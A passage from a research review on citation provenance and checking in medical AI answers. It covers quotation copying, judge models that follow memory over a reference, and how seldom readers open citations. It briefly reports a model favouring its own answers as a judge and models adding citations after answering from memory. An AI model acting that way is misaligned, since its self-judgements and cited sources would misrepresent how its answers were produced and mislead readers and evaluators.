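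**Passages copied by software.** The model can also cite by giving the position of a sentence in the supplied document, as in *LongCite*, a system that Zhang and colleagues mention. If software then copies out that sentence, the quotation will match the document. This would help a model like Claude Haiku 4.5, which reproduced only 69% of its quotations accurately, but not Claude Opus 5, which reproduced all of its quotations accurately. The model can still cite the wrong sentence, or answer from memory and choose a sentence afterwards.

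How much completeness a system loses depends on what it does with claims that lack full support. Claude Opus 5 would lose about 63% of its claims if it deleted every claim that its quotation did not fully support. Most of those deletions would be unnecessary, because the missing evidence was usually in the sections it had read.

A system can decline to answer when it finds no evidence. Applied strictly, this rule would keep unsupported claims from memory out of the answer, provided the system judged the evidence correctly. It would also remove much correct material, since GPT-4o supplied most of the essential statements in Kim and colleagues' test even when the search had found no support for them.

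Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, sometimes cite no source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that Google displayed 327 without any citation. Uncited summaries were more common when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which official guidelines disagree. Britain's NICE guideline rules out cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, while a German report found a short-term benefit. The system has a hand-written list of four such disputes. When a question concerns one of them and the retrieved passages disagree, the system prompts the model to present both positions with their sources.

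The list covers only disputes between documents, and only those that somebody has entered. It also makes some answers less complete, because the system ranks the disputed passages lower in search results when a question does not trigger the list. A reader who does not ask about the dispute is therefore less likely to see it.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts between a model's memory and a source passage. The system scores how well the passage matches the question in topic and in fact, estimates whether the model could answer unaided, and passes all three scores to the model. It detected conflicts with an AUROC of 0.901. But the team built the examples by contradicting facts from Wikidata, a public database, without showing that the model knew those facts. Readers also learn of a conflict only if the developer displays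 the scores to them.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions on rare diseases from a network of facts tied to published papers. Three neurologists rated its answers easier to verify than an unaided model's, though one of them saw only five or six answers from each. The system's coverage is limited to the facts that someone has added to the network.

### Whether support is enough

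Masimov and colleagues' results also support an argument against studying provenance at all. GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers without documents, so every claim that passed the check unchanged came from memory, and its citation was post-rationalised, meaning it was added afterwards. Yet 95 of the 100 accepted claims that the doctor reviewed were correct. The argument is that the source of a claim doesn't matter if a guideline supports it and the reader can open the guideline. A cardiologist may likewise state a threshold from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody would call that reference false. Readers can also check support themselves, whereas testing provenance requires repeated runs or access to the model's weights.

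The argument works for a single claim with one authoritative source. It is weaker when the evidence is mixed, because a search for support starts from the conclusion. If a model has memorised that cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with ME/CFS, a search for that claim will probably find the German report. If it has memorised the opposite, the search will probably find the NICE guideline. Either citation would be correct, and a reader who opened it would see no sign of the other document. Atomic fact-checking offers some protection, since any of the seven passages could contradict the claim. But it retrieves passages that resemble what the answer states and has no step that looks for what the answer left out.

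Finding a passage that supports a claim also doesn't show that the answer would change if the source did. A checking loop makes such a change more likely, because an outdated claim should fail the check once the new guideline is in the collection, but how much it helps depends on how many errors the checker catches. Vladika and colleagues' checker caught 47% of the false facts in the main test set. In Masimov and colleagues' study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations that the audit confirmed. If outdated claims are about as hard to catch as other errors, more than half would still appear, with links beside them, after a guideline update.

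A supporting passage is enough for a doctor who looks up one dose and reads the current guideline, or for a lawyer who needs the wording of a statute and opens it. Where the claim came from matters to a hospital that replaces a guideline and needs to know whether future answers will follow the new one, to reviewers summarising trials that disagree, and to anyone investigating why a system gave bad advice. In all of these cases, a person or program still has to compare the claim with the passage.

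### Model judges that overrule the reference

The program is usually another language model, with memorised knowledge of its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether that knowledge interferes with marking. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to mark the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A model that follows the instructions should now accept candidates that match the wrong reference and reject correct ones.

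The table shows how often five of the judges marked answers correctly on a set of science questions, where most models had their largest drops. A random replacement is another answer of the same type from the question set, and a plausible replacement is a believable wrong answer.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
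| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, so Llama, at 36.2%, must also have accepted answers that contradicted the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer a judge would have given from memory, which suggests that memory caused it. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

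Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, since it never lost more than 2.8 percentage points. The weakness still matters for atomic fact-checking, because Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o as their checker. For a model that has memorised the old advice, a revised guideline is much like a plausible replacement. However, marking against a short reference answer is a different task from reading guideline passages, so the effect may differ in size.

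A stronger judge can also share a weaker one's mistakes. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review GPT-4.1-mini's 235 mistaken flags, and it agreed with 113 of them. In *MedFact* (2025), a test of checking Chinese medical claims against evidence, people were right 88.9% of the time and GPT-4o was right 67.5% of the time. Judges do better when given little text. Zhang and colleagues' judge, which compared each claim with a few short quotations, agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

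The choice of judge can change which system seems best. Chen's judge, a small Llama model, scored ARCagent at 95.3% and its underlying model, Grok-4.20, at 91.1% without retrieval. Three medical graduate students rated them at 93.6% and 94.1%, which removes ARCagent's advantage. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. When those three models judged the same answers, they generally picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

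### Whether readers open the citations

Readers can also check an answer's citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations came from a web search that the researchers ran on the finished answer, so even the relevant ones were not the model's sources. For some participants, the researchers replaced these citations with links from other people's questions.

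Citations raised participants' trust in the answers, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and even hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as a check. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because doubts had led them to check.

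Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Links again raised trust in AI search results, but it made no difference whether they were valid, broken or invented. The two studies' results may differ because an irrelevant address can look wrong at a glance, while readers often have to click an invented one to find that it leads nowhere.

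People seldom check references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The rates of hovering over and clicking on references both stayed below 25% for every chatbot, and satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the pattern matches the larger experiment by Ding and colleagues.

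None of those participants were professionals answering for a patient or a client, who have more reason to check. The evidence on doctors is thinner and not very reassuring. In Feng and colleagues' main comparison, physicians rated source quality without seeing the answers' citations, so they can only have judged by what the prose mentioned. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure, and it had also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians how a prediction tool for blood cancer had performed in validation. They then rated the tool as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation they had just read about.

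Better presentation can make claims easier to check. UroBot, the urology chatbot in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), shows a preview of the source text with each reference, so a doctor can compare the answer with its source without leaving the page. Atomic fact-checking also makes checking easier because each link concerns one small claim. In a randomised trial of cancer recommendations, Adams, Marx and colleagues found that this format raised clinicians' trust (*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, 2026). Higher trust helps patients only if clinicians place it in correct claims, and a false claim that the checker missed can still carry a link.
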